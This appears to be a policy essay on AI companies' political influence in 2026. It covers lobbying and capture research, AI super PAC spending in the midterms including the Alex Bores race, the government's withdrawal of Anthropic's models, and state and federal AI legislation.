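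The permit is the most convincing of these examples, since two people are unlikely to independently propose something so specific. The argument about open models is weaker evidence, because the government received more than 10,000 comments, and companies outside Dinesh's seven, such as Hugging Face, which hosts open models, had asked for the same thing. The president's advisers may also have wanted it already.

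Dinesh argues that the similarities can't be coincidence because the law requires agencies to consider the comments they receive. But that requirement applies to binding regulations, and the plan wasn't one. Even when the requirement applies, an agency can consider a comment and reject it.

Dinesh's main example of companies not getting what they wanted is export controls. Google, OpenAI and Meta had asked for looser controls, and the plan called for stricter enforcement. But Google and OpenAI had complained about a Biden-era rule that limited chip exports to most countries, and the administration had announced in May that it would scrap the rule. In December, it lifted restrictions on chip sales to China. Someone who looked only at the plan would have counted export controls as a defeat for the companies, even though they got much of what they wanted elsewhere.

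A list of policies that companies liked, however long, can't show whether the companies influenced those policies or merely agreed with them. Gilens and Page's data on public opinion has the same limitation.

Sudden changes that companies didn't choose can help researchers measure influence. The economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator, and found that their revenue fell by 24% when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much as before, so clients had evidently been paying partly for the connection. The drop shows how much clients valued the connection, but not whether it changed any decisions. Researchers could use the same approach to test whether an AI company has fewer of its requests granted after its allies leave the White House.

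### Tracing the evidence that companies supply

Companies might also influence officials by supplying most of the facts. When an American agency plans a rule, it usually has to publish a draft and let anyone comment. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the evidence in comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. From 13,698 comments, they kept the 2,664 substantial ones, leaving out mass campaigns and attachments of less than two pages. They then used a language model to extract every source those comments cited.

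Businesses cited less evidence than most other organisations. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and trade associations about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which mostly cited websites. Businesses weren't unusually likely to cite their own work. Over half of all self-citations came from 38 commenters of various kinds.

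These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence in public comments. But Tran and colleagues point out that the results don't show companies lack influence, because companies can also reach officials through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. The business group also includes every kind of company, not just AI developers. And a developer may have the most useful evidence, such as unpublished tests of its own models, but no publication to cite.

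Tran and colleagues measured what people sent to regulators but not how much of it regulators used, and other research suggests a large gap between the two. They cite Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned a comment, especially one from a well-resourced group, to reject it in a way that would stand up in court.

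Researchers could trace evidence from a comment into a rule by comparing the draft with the final version and checking whether a new provision relied on a source that only one commenter had supplied. Such reliance would be stronger evidence of influence than similar wording, but this method would miss anything a company had told officials before they wrote the draft.

### Cataloguing the methods of influence

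Regulatory capture happens when officials serve the industry they are supposed to regulate instead of the public. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 mechanisms that could bring it about, based on earlier research and ten months of weekly discussions about the news:

| Category | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | Lobbying; private meetings; political contributions; economic threats against governments |
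| Conflicting involvement | Revolving door; involvement in rulemaking without a legal mandate; officials' stakes in companies |
| Market influence | Setting standards through industry groups; setting standards through monopoly; organising small companies to oppose a policy; economic threats against competitors |
| Elusion of law | Disregarding laws; misinterpreting laws; moving work elsewhere; exploiting weak regulation; retaliation; bribery |
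| Influence on knowledge and debate | Sponsoring events; funding research and education; public campaigns; hype; playing the victim; playing down harms; speculative studies; empty claims to be ethical; governments adopting the industry's framing; passing off private interests as public ones |

The list helps capture influence that counting money would miss, since most of these mechanisms would never appear in a lobbying report. Birhane and colleagues then looked for the mechanisms in 100 news articles. They took 25 from a collection they had compiled with other researchers, and 75 from Reuters' coverage of AI regulation around three international summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. They found 249 instances across 89 of the articles, most often attempts to shape public debate or get round existing laws.

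Two people read each article separately and listed the mechanisms they saw. Their lists matched exactly for only 21 of the 100 articles and had nothing in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement until they agreed or dropped the label. This probably removed many mistakes, but another pair might well have ended up with a different list.

The count also depends heavily on which articles people read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles in the researchers' collection and 3% of those from Reuters. Most lobbying isn't newsworthy because companies do it every working day.

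Birhane and colleagues say they didn't measure how much capture occurs or whether these methods change policy. They still conclude that governments should treat capture as an emergency. Their count can't establish this, because a company can exaggerate what its product does, or complain about unfair rules, without changing any official's decision. The catalogue is more useful for deciding where to look for influence than for measuring it.

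### Indicators to track each year

A few indicators from different sources would be more informative than one overall score, which would require assuming how many meetings are worth a million dollars. Researchers would need to choose which policy questions to study before they knew the results, because otherwise they could select only those on which the companies got their way. They should include some questions on which developers disagree with one another, and some on which developers agree but most voters disagree with them.

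| Indicator | Source | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| HHI of developers' lobbying, both by company and with allies on state AI laws counted as one | Quarterly reports to Congress | Budgets cover many subjects; influence may need no spending |
| Each side's share of election spending by AI-funded groups | Federal Election Commission records | Nonprofits can hide donors; unspent money can also influence politicians |
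| Essential public services that one developer could halt, and the time needed to replace it | Government contracts and yearly switching tests | Secret contracts; officials' reliance on a company's advice |
| Former officials among developers' lobbyists | Lobbyists' disclosures of past government jobs | Advisers who don't register as lobbyists |
| How often policy matches developers' wishes, and how often it matches the majority's, on a fixed list of questions | Company submissions, opinion polls and final laws | Agreement can look like influence; nobody knows what would have happened otherwise |

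These indicators can move in opposite directions. If Anthropic doubled its lobbying budget and then joined the other five companies in opposing state AI laws, the HHI by company would fall and the HHI by position would rise to 10,000. The HHI by position would matter more to a state legislator trying to pass such a law.

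## Did AI companies' money decide elections in 2026?

Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. When he ran for Congress in 2026, a group funded by AI investors and executives spent more than $8m to defeat him, and groups that favour regulation spent about twice as much to help him. He lost to a candidate who had supported the same law.

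The 2026 midterms were the first American elections in which AI money played a large part. AI super PACs spent $79m on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). If voters can check AI developers, they should be able to elect legislators whom the developers spend money to defeat. Voters did so several times in 2026, but the super PACs spent little in races where their money could have changed the result.

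### A strategy borrowed from crypto

The AI groups copied Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by cryptocurrency companies. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Fairshake builds up a huge reserve of money, spends it against candidates who want rules the industry opposes, and uses some to support friendly candidates in both parties. In 2024 it spent heavily to unseat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator sceptical of crypto, and claimed credit when he lost. Congress then passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) presents the law as a result of Fairshake's spending. That may be partly true, but the 2024 elections also produced a president and a Congress that were friendlier to crypto for other reasons.

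Fairshake's advertisements in the closest races of 2024 didn't mention crypto, as Fortune (2024) pointed out. Similarly, AI groups' advertisements have often not mentioned AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, that called him a "MAGA warrior" and praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China". American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future, spent about $372,000 showing it, and Gober won the nomination.

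A Texan who voted for Gober because of that advertisement wasn't voting for looser rules on AI, and probably didn't know that AI investors had paid for it, though Gober knew. This sort of campaign can win a legislator's gratitude without changing anyone's mind about AI.

### The primaries

In early March, Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and one national standard, won all three of the Republican House primaries it had entered, spending at least $500,000 on each, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Axios thought the seats were so Republican that the group was almost guaranteed three new allies in Congress, but one winner, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, lost in November. Later in March, AI and crypto groups together spent nearly $20m on Democratic primaries in Illinois and mostly lost, Brown (2026) reported in *AI and Crypto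 spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*. At least $12.8m of that was crypto money spent against two candidates who won.

CNBC found that by early July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries. Two hadn't had their primaries yet, and only Jesse Jackson Jr., in Illinois, had lost. Public First Action, the rival network partly funded by Anthropic, had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

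Two networks that disagree about regulation had each won over 90% of their decided primaries. Both could do this because they mostly stayed out of each other's races and picked strong candidates. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, said that AI groups usually back incumbents. Only four House incumbents lost a primary in 2024, so a group that backed incumbents at random could expect to win nearly every primary.

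### The fight over Alex Bores

The Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, was the only race in which the two networks fought each other at full strength. Leading the Future spent about $8m against Bores. Public First spent about $15m for him, and Rogelberg puts the total from all the groups that favour AI safety rules at $19m. The race drew more than $40m of outside money and was the most expensive House primary of the year. Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, won with 39% of the vote.

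Leading the Future got the defeat it had paid for, but the winner, Lasher, doesn't agree with it. He co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wants a moratorium on new data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech, he promised the AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you".

The attacks may not have hurt Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But Calvin sympathises with Bores's side, and the money spent supporting Bores could explain his rise just as well.

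The result also doesn't show that money is unimportant. Bores had more than twice as much AI money for him as against him, but Lasher had help from a $10m contribution by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Adding that to Leading the Future's spending brings the total against Bores to about $18m, compared with about $19m for him. Lasher was also the favourite.

AI developers may have gained more from changes to the RAISE Act than from the defeat of its co-author, Alex Bores. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. CNBC reports that Leading the Future then supported the law but still opposed Bores for pushing the stricter version.

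### The general election

The AI groups became much more cautious after the primaries. By late October the two main networks had spent $50.7m on primaries and $8.5m on the general election, according to Sledge's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (The Intercept, 2026). Sledge calculated that about 5% of the networks' spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future finished with just over $20m in the bank, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

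South Carolina was the main exception. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8m on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate, some of it in her primary runoff. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her by 51.1% to 46.7%.

The table shows some of the AI groups' other spending on seats with competitive races in November, including some money that went to primaries. The figures come from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that supports the AI industry. Tech workers and teachers' unions fund Guardrails Alliance, which wants stricter rules.

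| Race | Group | Aim | Spending | Achieved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | Elect Darline Graham (R) | $4.8m | No |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Elect Mike Rogers (R) | $1.0m | No |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First | Elect Rhett Marques (R) | $0.96m | No |
| Florida 25th district | Public First | Elect Scott Singer (R) | $0.86m | No |
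| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Re-elect Susan Collins (R) | $0.81m | No |
| North Carolina 1st district | Guardrails Alliance | Defeat Laurie Buckhout (R) | $0.61m | Yes |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First | Defeat Gabe Evans (R) | $0.60m | Yes |
| Montana 1st district | Leading the Future | Elect Aaron Flint (R) | $0.59m | No |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future | Elect Laurie Buckhout (R) | $0.51m | No |
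| Nebraska Senate | Public First | Re-elect Pete Ricketts (R) | $0.27m | Yes |
| Florida 25th district | Leading the Future | Re-elect Jared Moskowitz (D) | $0.26m | Yes |

Democrats won every race in the table in which they ran. Ricketts, the only Republican winner, ran against an independent. Someone who knew only the candidates' parties could therefore have predicted every result, regardless of which side of the AI debate spent money.

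The networks' overall records follow the same pattern. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Leading the Future lost all three of its competitive races (South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina) and won in safe seats and in Moskowitz's district. Public First supported candidates from both parties. Its Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's first major bill on advanced AI, but its Republicans mostly lost.

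Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, tried to defeat ten candidates between them in the general election, and all ten lost. Gage warns against reading too much into this, since most of the targets were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats. The national swing can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles, but one race is weak evidence of the groups' influence.

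### What a win rate measures

Many reports of the results combined AI money with crypto money, for a total of about $250m, of which crypto groups spent about $170m. By the morning after the election, White counted twelve competitive races with a clear result, and the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of them. The two industries had spent $74.7m on the losing side of those races, but about $64m of that was crypto money spent in one race, in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat.

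Fairshake described its year as a success, with wins in 86 of the 93 races it entered, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5m went to the losing side.

If Fairshake's money had no effect and each competitive race was a coin toss, Fairshake could expect to win the 74 safe races and 9 of the other 18, or 83 out of 92 (90%). By White's count, it won 84. A group with no influence on voters could therefore win over 90% of its races by mostly backing favourites.

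The same caution applies to low win rates. If a group backed only candidates who were likely to lose, and its money raised their chances from 20% to 40%, most of them would still lose despite the large effect. White's tracker, *Election results*, counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or as leaning towards one party, so some of these races still have a favourite. To measure the money's influence, researchers would need to compare the results with what was likely to happen without it.

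### Why did so many of their candidates lose?

The national swing is the simplest explanation. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. They also won Senate races in Kansas, where AI groups spent only $81,000, and in Texas, where the spending came from crypto groups. According to Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, the national mood was a little over four points more Democratic than public information had suggested. Graham lost by 4.4 points, so a surprise of that size could account for nearly all of her margin.

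Other rich donors did badly too. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) lists among the losers the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson, who were running for office themselves, and a Texas candidate backed by Elon Musk. Since so much other money failed that year, the failure of AI money probably doesn't need a special explanation.

Public anger over data centres probably played some part. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) notes that about seven in ten Americans oppose building one in their area. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. These votes are the clearest evidence from 2026 that citizens can restrain the AI industry, because people could vote on data centres without also choosing a party.

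It's harder to tell how much AI affected the choice of candidates. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision. But in a New York Times/Siena poll that let people name their single most important issue, fewer than 0.5% named either one, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*. The two results are consistent because a voter can consider an issue a major factor without ranking it first. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, add that even more people cited corruption and the cost of living as factors. Some voters who cited the cost of living may have been thinking of data centres raising their electricity bills.

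Research on campaigns suggests that money would probably have done little in November anyway. The economist Steven Levitt studied pairs of candidates who ran against each other more than once, which removes most of the effect of one candidate being better than the other. He found in 1994 that an extra $100,000 of spending in a House race, or about $250,000 today, gained a candidate at most a third of a percentage point of the vote. By that estimate, the $590,000 spent on Aaron Flint in Montana would have gained him less than one point, and he lost by nearly six. Levitt's figures come from a period when campaigns were much cheaper, so the same money may have even less effect today.

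The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reached a similar conclusion in 2018, after combining 49 field experiments on door-knocking, phone calls, mail and advertising. Their best estimate of the effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Most voters choose by party, and by the autumn they have heard plenty about both candidates. Persuasion sometimes worked months before the election, but the effect usually wore off by election day.

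Other research suggests that campaign money has more influence. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw found that television advertising affects how people vote, and that it has a larger effect in races for Congress and state offices than for president. Kalla and Broockman also found larger effects in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. So the AI groups were probably sensible to spend most of their money on primaries. A safe seat with an open primary was the cheapest place to try to choose a member of Congress.

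### Friends and fear

Groups with money can influence legislators even if they can't sway many voters. Sledge suggests on The Intercept's podcast that the AI groups may have backed candidates in safe seats just to have a few friends in Congress, since a handful of members can sometimes stop a bill. Nearly all of these candidates took office, and many will serve for decades.

Donations seem to help donors get meetings with senior congressional officials. In an earlier experiment, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet with local supporters. When the request mentioned that the supporters were donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend. It is less clear that donations change how members of Congress vote. In a 2003 review of about 40 studies, Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues found that three-quarters of the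 estimates showed no significant effect. But donors may have more influence earlier in lawmaking, over which bills reach a vote.

The groups may also care more about frightening legislators than about beating any one of them. White argues in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that a single new member like Bores would have had little effect on AI law, and that the groups spent the money largely to send a message to other politicians. Kovacevich similarly told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was warning politicians not to lead a campaign for regulation without the industry, while Public First was promising to support those who did.

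Such a threat can work even if the money rarely changes results. Suppose a congresswoman has a 95% chance of re-election, and a $5m campaign against her would cut that to 90%. She would probably still win, but sponsoring a strict AI bill would double her risk of losing her job. If a hundred members drop their bills for this reason, the group stops those bills without spending any money. Wilkins, in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, quotes a prediction that in many cases "it is going to be easier to say nothing".

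Election results can't show how many bills legislators never wrote for fear of AI money, but there are signs that this fear was fading by November. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, kept campaigning for an AI transparency bill despite pressure from the White House, attacked AI super PACs by name, and won his state Senate race. Sledge noticed general-election candidates competing to look like the stronger supporter of AI regulation. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's super PACs after their defeats. Fairshake's 2024 claim that it had ended Sherrod Brown's Senate career is also less frightening now that he is returning to the Senate.

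All the groups said they would continue. Leading the Future told reporters that it was planning for several elections and that 2028 would be the real test. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although most of the Republican candidates it backed had lost. Guardrails Alliance said it wanted to make AI money politically toxic. OpenAI's Sam Altman had conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

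### Rival funders as a check

AI companies that wanted light regulation faced well-funded opponents as well as unfriendly voters. According to Gage, groups on the industry's side spent $27.9m, while groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4m. The industry's side was far ahead in fundraising in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), but it left much of its money unspent.

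Some of the opposition was independent of AI developers, such as the teachers' unions behind Guardrails Alliance. But the largest network on that side depended heavily on Anthropic and its staff. Anthropic says its donations to Public First Action are for educating the public and can't go to election campaigns. Even so, when one donor pays for a nonprofit's educational work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other money on elections. If Anthropic changed its mind about regulation, or agreed a common position with OpenAI, candidates like Bores would lose most of their financial support.

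The companies could also spend far more than they did. AI groups spent $79m, which is about 0.5% of the $16bn that all campaigns and groups raised for the 2026 elections, and about what OpenAI takes in every two days. Voters may find it harder to resist ten times as much money, especially in primaries.

The swing to the Democrats also made it unusually easy for voters to defeat the industry's candidates in 2026, since most of those in close races were Republicans. If the country had swung four points the other way, Graham, Flint and Buckhout might all have won, and the same $79m would have looked very well spent.

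## When a government restrains an AI developer, is that democratic control?

Five months before the midterms, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models. Congress hadn't voted on the withdrawal, no published rule required it, and no judge had reviewed it. So a government can still restrain a leading AI developer, but citizens may have little control over how it does so.

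A city can close a filthy restaurant in two ways. An inspector can apply a hygiene code that the council passed, publish her findings and let the owner appeal. Or the mayor can call the owner and suggest closing. Both protect the customers. But the mayor could make the same call to an owner who supports his opponent, and other owners would learn to stay on good terms with the mayor.

Under control by law, legislators set rules in advance, the people affected can go to court, and the public can see what happened. Under discretionary control, an official decides each case, often in private. Discretionary control can stop a company from doing something dangerous and still concentrate power, because the official gains the power the company loses.

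The difference is one of degree, since every law leaves officials some discretion. Presidential decisions also have some democratic backing, because voters elect presidents. But voters judge presidents at most once every four years, on their whole record, and can't judge decisions they never hear about.

| Case | Who decided | Authority | Who could appeal | Did developers get what they asked for? |
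|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, February 2026 | Defense secretary | Two procurement laws | Anthropic, in federal court | No |
| Order on testing new models, June 2026 | President | No specific statute | Nobody, under the order itself | Mostly |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Commerce secretary | Export-control law | Anthropic and its customers, on narrow grounds | Only after 18 days and new promises |
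| Proposed ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Congress | Its power to make laws | States, if it had passed | No |
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | President | Control over federal lawsuits and grants | States, in federal court | Partly |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Legislature and governor | State law | Developers, in court | Partly |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Legislature and governor | State law | Developers, in court | Largely |
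| Delay of EU rules, 2026 | European Parliament and national governments | EU law | Governments and EU institutions, in the EU's court | Largely |

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had supplied its models to the Pentagon on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation effectively barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, according to the think tank Habtoor Research.

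The Pentagon argued that elected officials and Congress should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier able to veto an operation has a power nobody voted to give it. On its face, this was a democratic argument. Anthropic replied that today's models aren't reliable enough to choose targets alone. It also argued that surveillance law hasn't caught up with AI that could build a profile of every citizen from data the government can legally buy.

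Even if the Pentagon was right about who should decide, it could have bought from another developer. OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The designation went further than changing suppliers, because it also affected what other companies could buy.

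The legal basis for the designation was weak. One of the two procurement laws lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if an adversary might use that supplier to sabotage them, but Anthropic was an American company that had openly refused a contract term. In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation made under that law, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

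In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under the second law while it considered the case. It gave more weight to the military's need to manage its suppliers during a conflict than to one company's financial losses. The administration was still fighting Anthropic in court that August.

Anthropic therefore got a hearing and a partial victory within two months, which is quick for a lawsuit. But it was worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A start-up that sold mainly to defence contractors might have gone bankrupt or given in before the first ruling.

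### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

After Anthropic revealed in April how good its Mythos model was at hacking, the White House drafted an order on testing such models before release. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with each model, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The president rejected that draft and signed a version with 30 days on 2 June, so those companies got about four-fifths of the cut they wanted.

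*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then volunteer to let the government examine a covered model before they release it to "trusted partners". By its terms, the order creates no mandatory licence and no right to sue over it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned that developers would have little ability to challenge a decision to cover their model.

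CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took the order as a sign that the administration still had little interest in regulating AI. Ten days after Trump signed it, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards for the general public. This included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

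The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models (trick them into ignoring their safeguards). S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the government based the decision on its own assessment of the risks. He wouldn't confirm or deny a report that the head of Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had complained to the White House about the models. Kessler said the letter hadn't needed approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

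There is a reasonable case for this sort of power. If a new model really let anyone hack into hospitals, waiting for Congress to act would be reckless, and publishing the evidence could show attackers how to do it.

Anthropic denied that the danger was anything like this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* said the company had seen only a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed, however, that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and open process set out in law. The public couldn't judge who was right about the jailbreak, because the government hadn't published its evidence.

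### Was it legal?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department often sends such letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers, but had never sent one this broad.

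Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the department had the authority. The letter applied to all foreigners, but the rule it cited is about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China. The letter also treated access to a model as an export of the model, but customers receive only answers to their questions, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

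The department could reply that a foreign company can use a model's answers to train a copy. But people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version customers run, and the rules still don't count showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

A court might never have settled the question. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the main law for challenging federal agencies, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

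Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that in negotiations with the government, Anthropic promised to let federal officials test future models before release and to assign research teams to the government's priorities. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have worried about a company whose products the government could switch off at will.

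Other companies understood that the government could restrain them too. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a few partners at the government's request, without having been sent a letter, and it released the model more widely in July after the administration approved. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process.

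### Who gains when officials decide?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system that Congress never authorised. Its example is a president who secretly lets the Republican Party, but not the Democratic Party, use a new model before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened. The James Madison Institute, on the right, also worries that an administration could demand concessions from a company in exchange for approval, since every week of delay costs the company money.

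Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the largest AI companies could also benefit. The June order lets developers and officials choose the "trusted partners" together, but it does not state any selection criteria or how long the partners' privileged access can last. A company with allies in the White House could use this to keep smaller rivals away from the best models. One law firm was already advising clients to approach agencies early to improve their chances of selection.

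So far, the White House seems to have gained more than the companies. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found that some industry leaders missed Biden-style regulation, which suggests that vague rules don't suit them. A company can dislike the system, though, and still want its models approved before its competitors'. A developer that needs the president's approval for its next model also has a strong reason not to oppose him on anything else, which makes the industry a weaker check on the president.

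House members wrote to the commerce secretary within a week of the withdrawal, and the July hearing produced the fullest public explanation for it. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. But these members couldn't reverse the decision, and V-Dem's experts had already recorded a steep fall in congressional oversight in 2025. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration still hadn't published the voluntary framework it had completed in August.

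### The fight over state AI laws

While the president was gaining control over AI releases, the industry's allies in Congress were trying to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explains that a Senate committee then made the moratorium a condition for receiving federal broadband money, because Senate rules keep matters unrelated to the budget out of such bills. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, but that vote overstates the opposition, because the moratorium's supporters joined the majority once they knew they had lost.

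Republican leaders tried again in December, through the annual defence bill, and failed. Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from them. A president can't repeal a state law, so California's and New York's laws stayed on the books. But the order gave the industry part of what Congress had refused it, including a link between broadband funding and state AI laws.

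Congress's later proposals overrode progressively less state law. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The lawyer Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for AI safety yet but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, it would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for the most advanced models. Trahan revised the bill after the midterms, and her version doesn't override stronger state laws.

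In about a year and a half, the proposals went from banning state AI laws for ten years to allowing stronger ones. The industry had money, the president's support and a friendly majority in the House, but still lost. This is fairly good evidence that a legislature can resist AI companies, though blocking a proposal is easier than passing a law.

### What developers won in California and New York

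The states passed laws, but weaker ones than their sponsors wanted. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for some disasters their models caused. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that legislators in several states turned from liability rules to transparency rules, partly because of the controversy over that bill.

California's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employee whistleblowers. Before passing it, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits. Anthropic supported the bill. OpenAI had asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead.

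The New York legislature's original RAISE Act would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated dropped the ban. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10m to $1m, about as much revenue as OpenAI took in every 40 minutes in 2025, and the maximum for later violations from $30m to $3m.

Both laws are examples of democratic control, even though companies influenced them. Citizens can read the drafts, compare them with the final text and vote against whoever weakened them, which they can't do with a classified test. But few voters follow amendments to a technical bill, while the companies pay people to do so. Much of the bargaining over the RAISE Act also happened in private between the governor's staff and legislators.

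### Three federal bills

Congress has been much slower than the president. By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had passed committees but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By early December there were three serious proposals for controlling the most advanced models (compared in Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

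| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before every release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for unintended actions by models |

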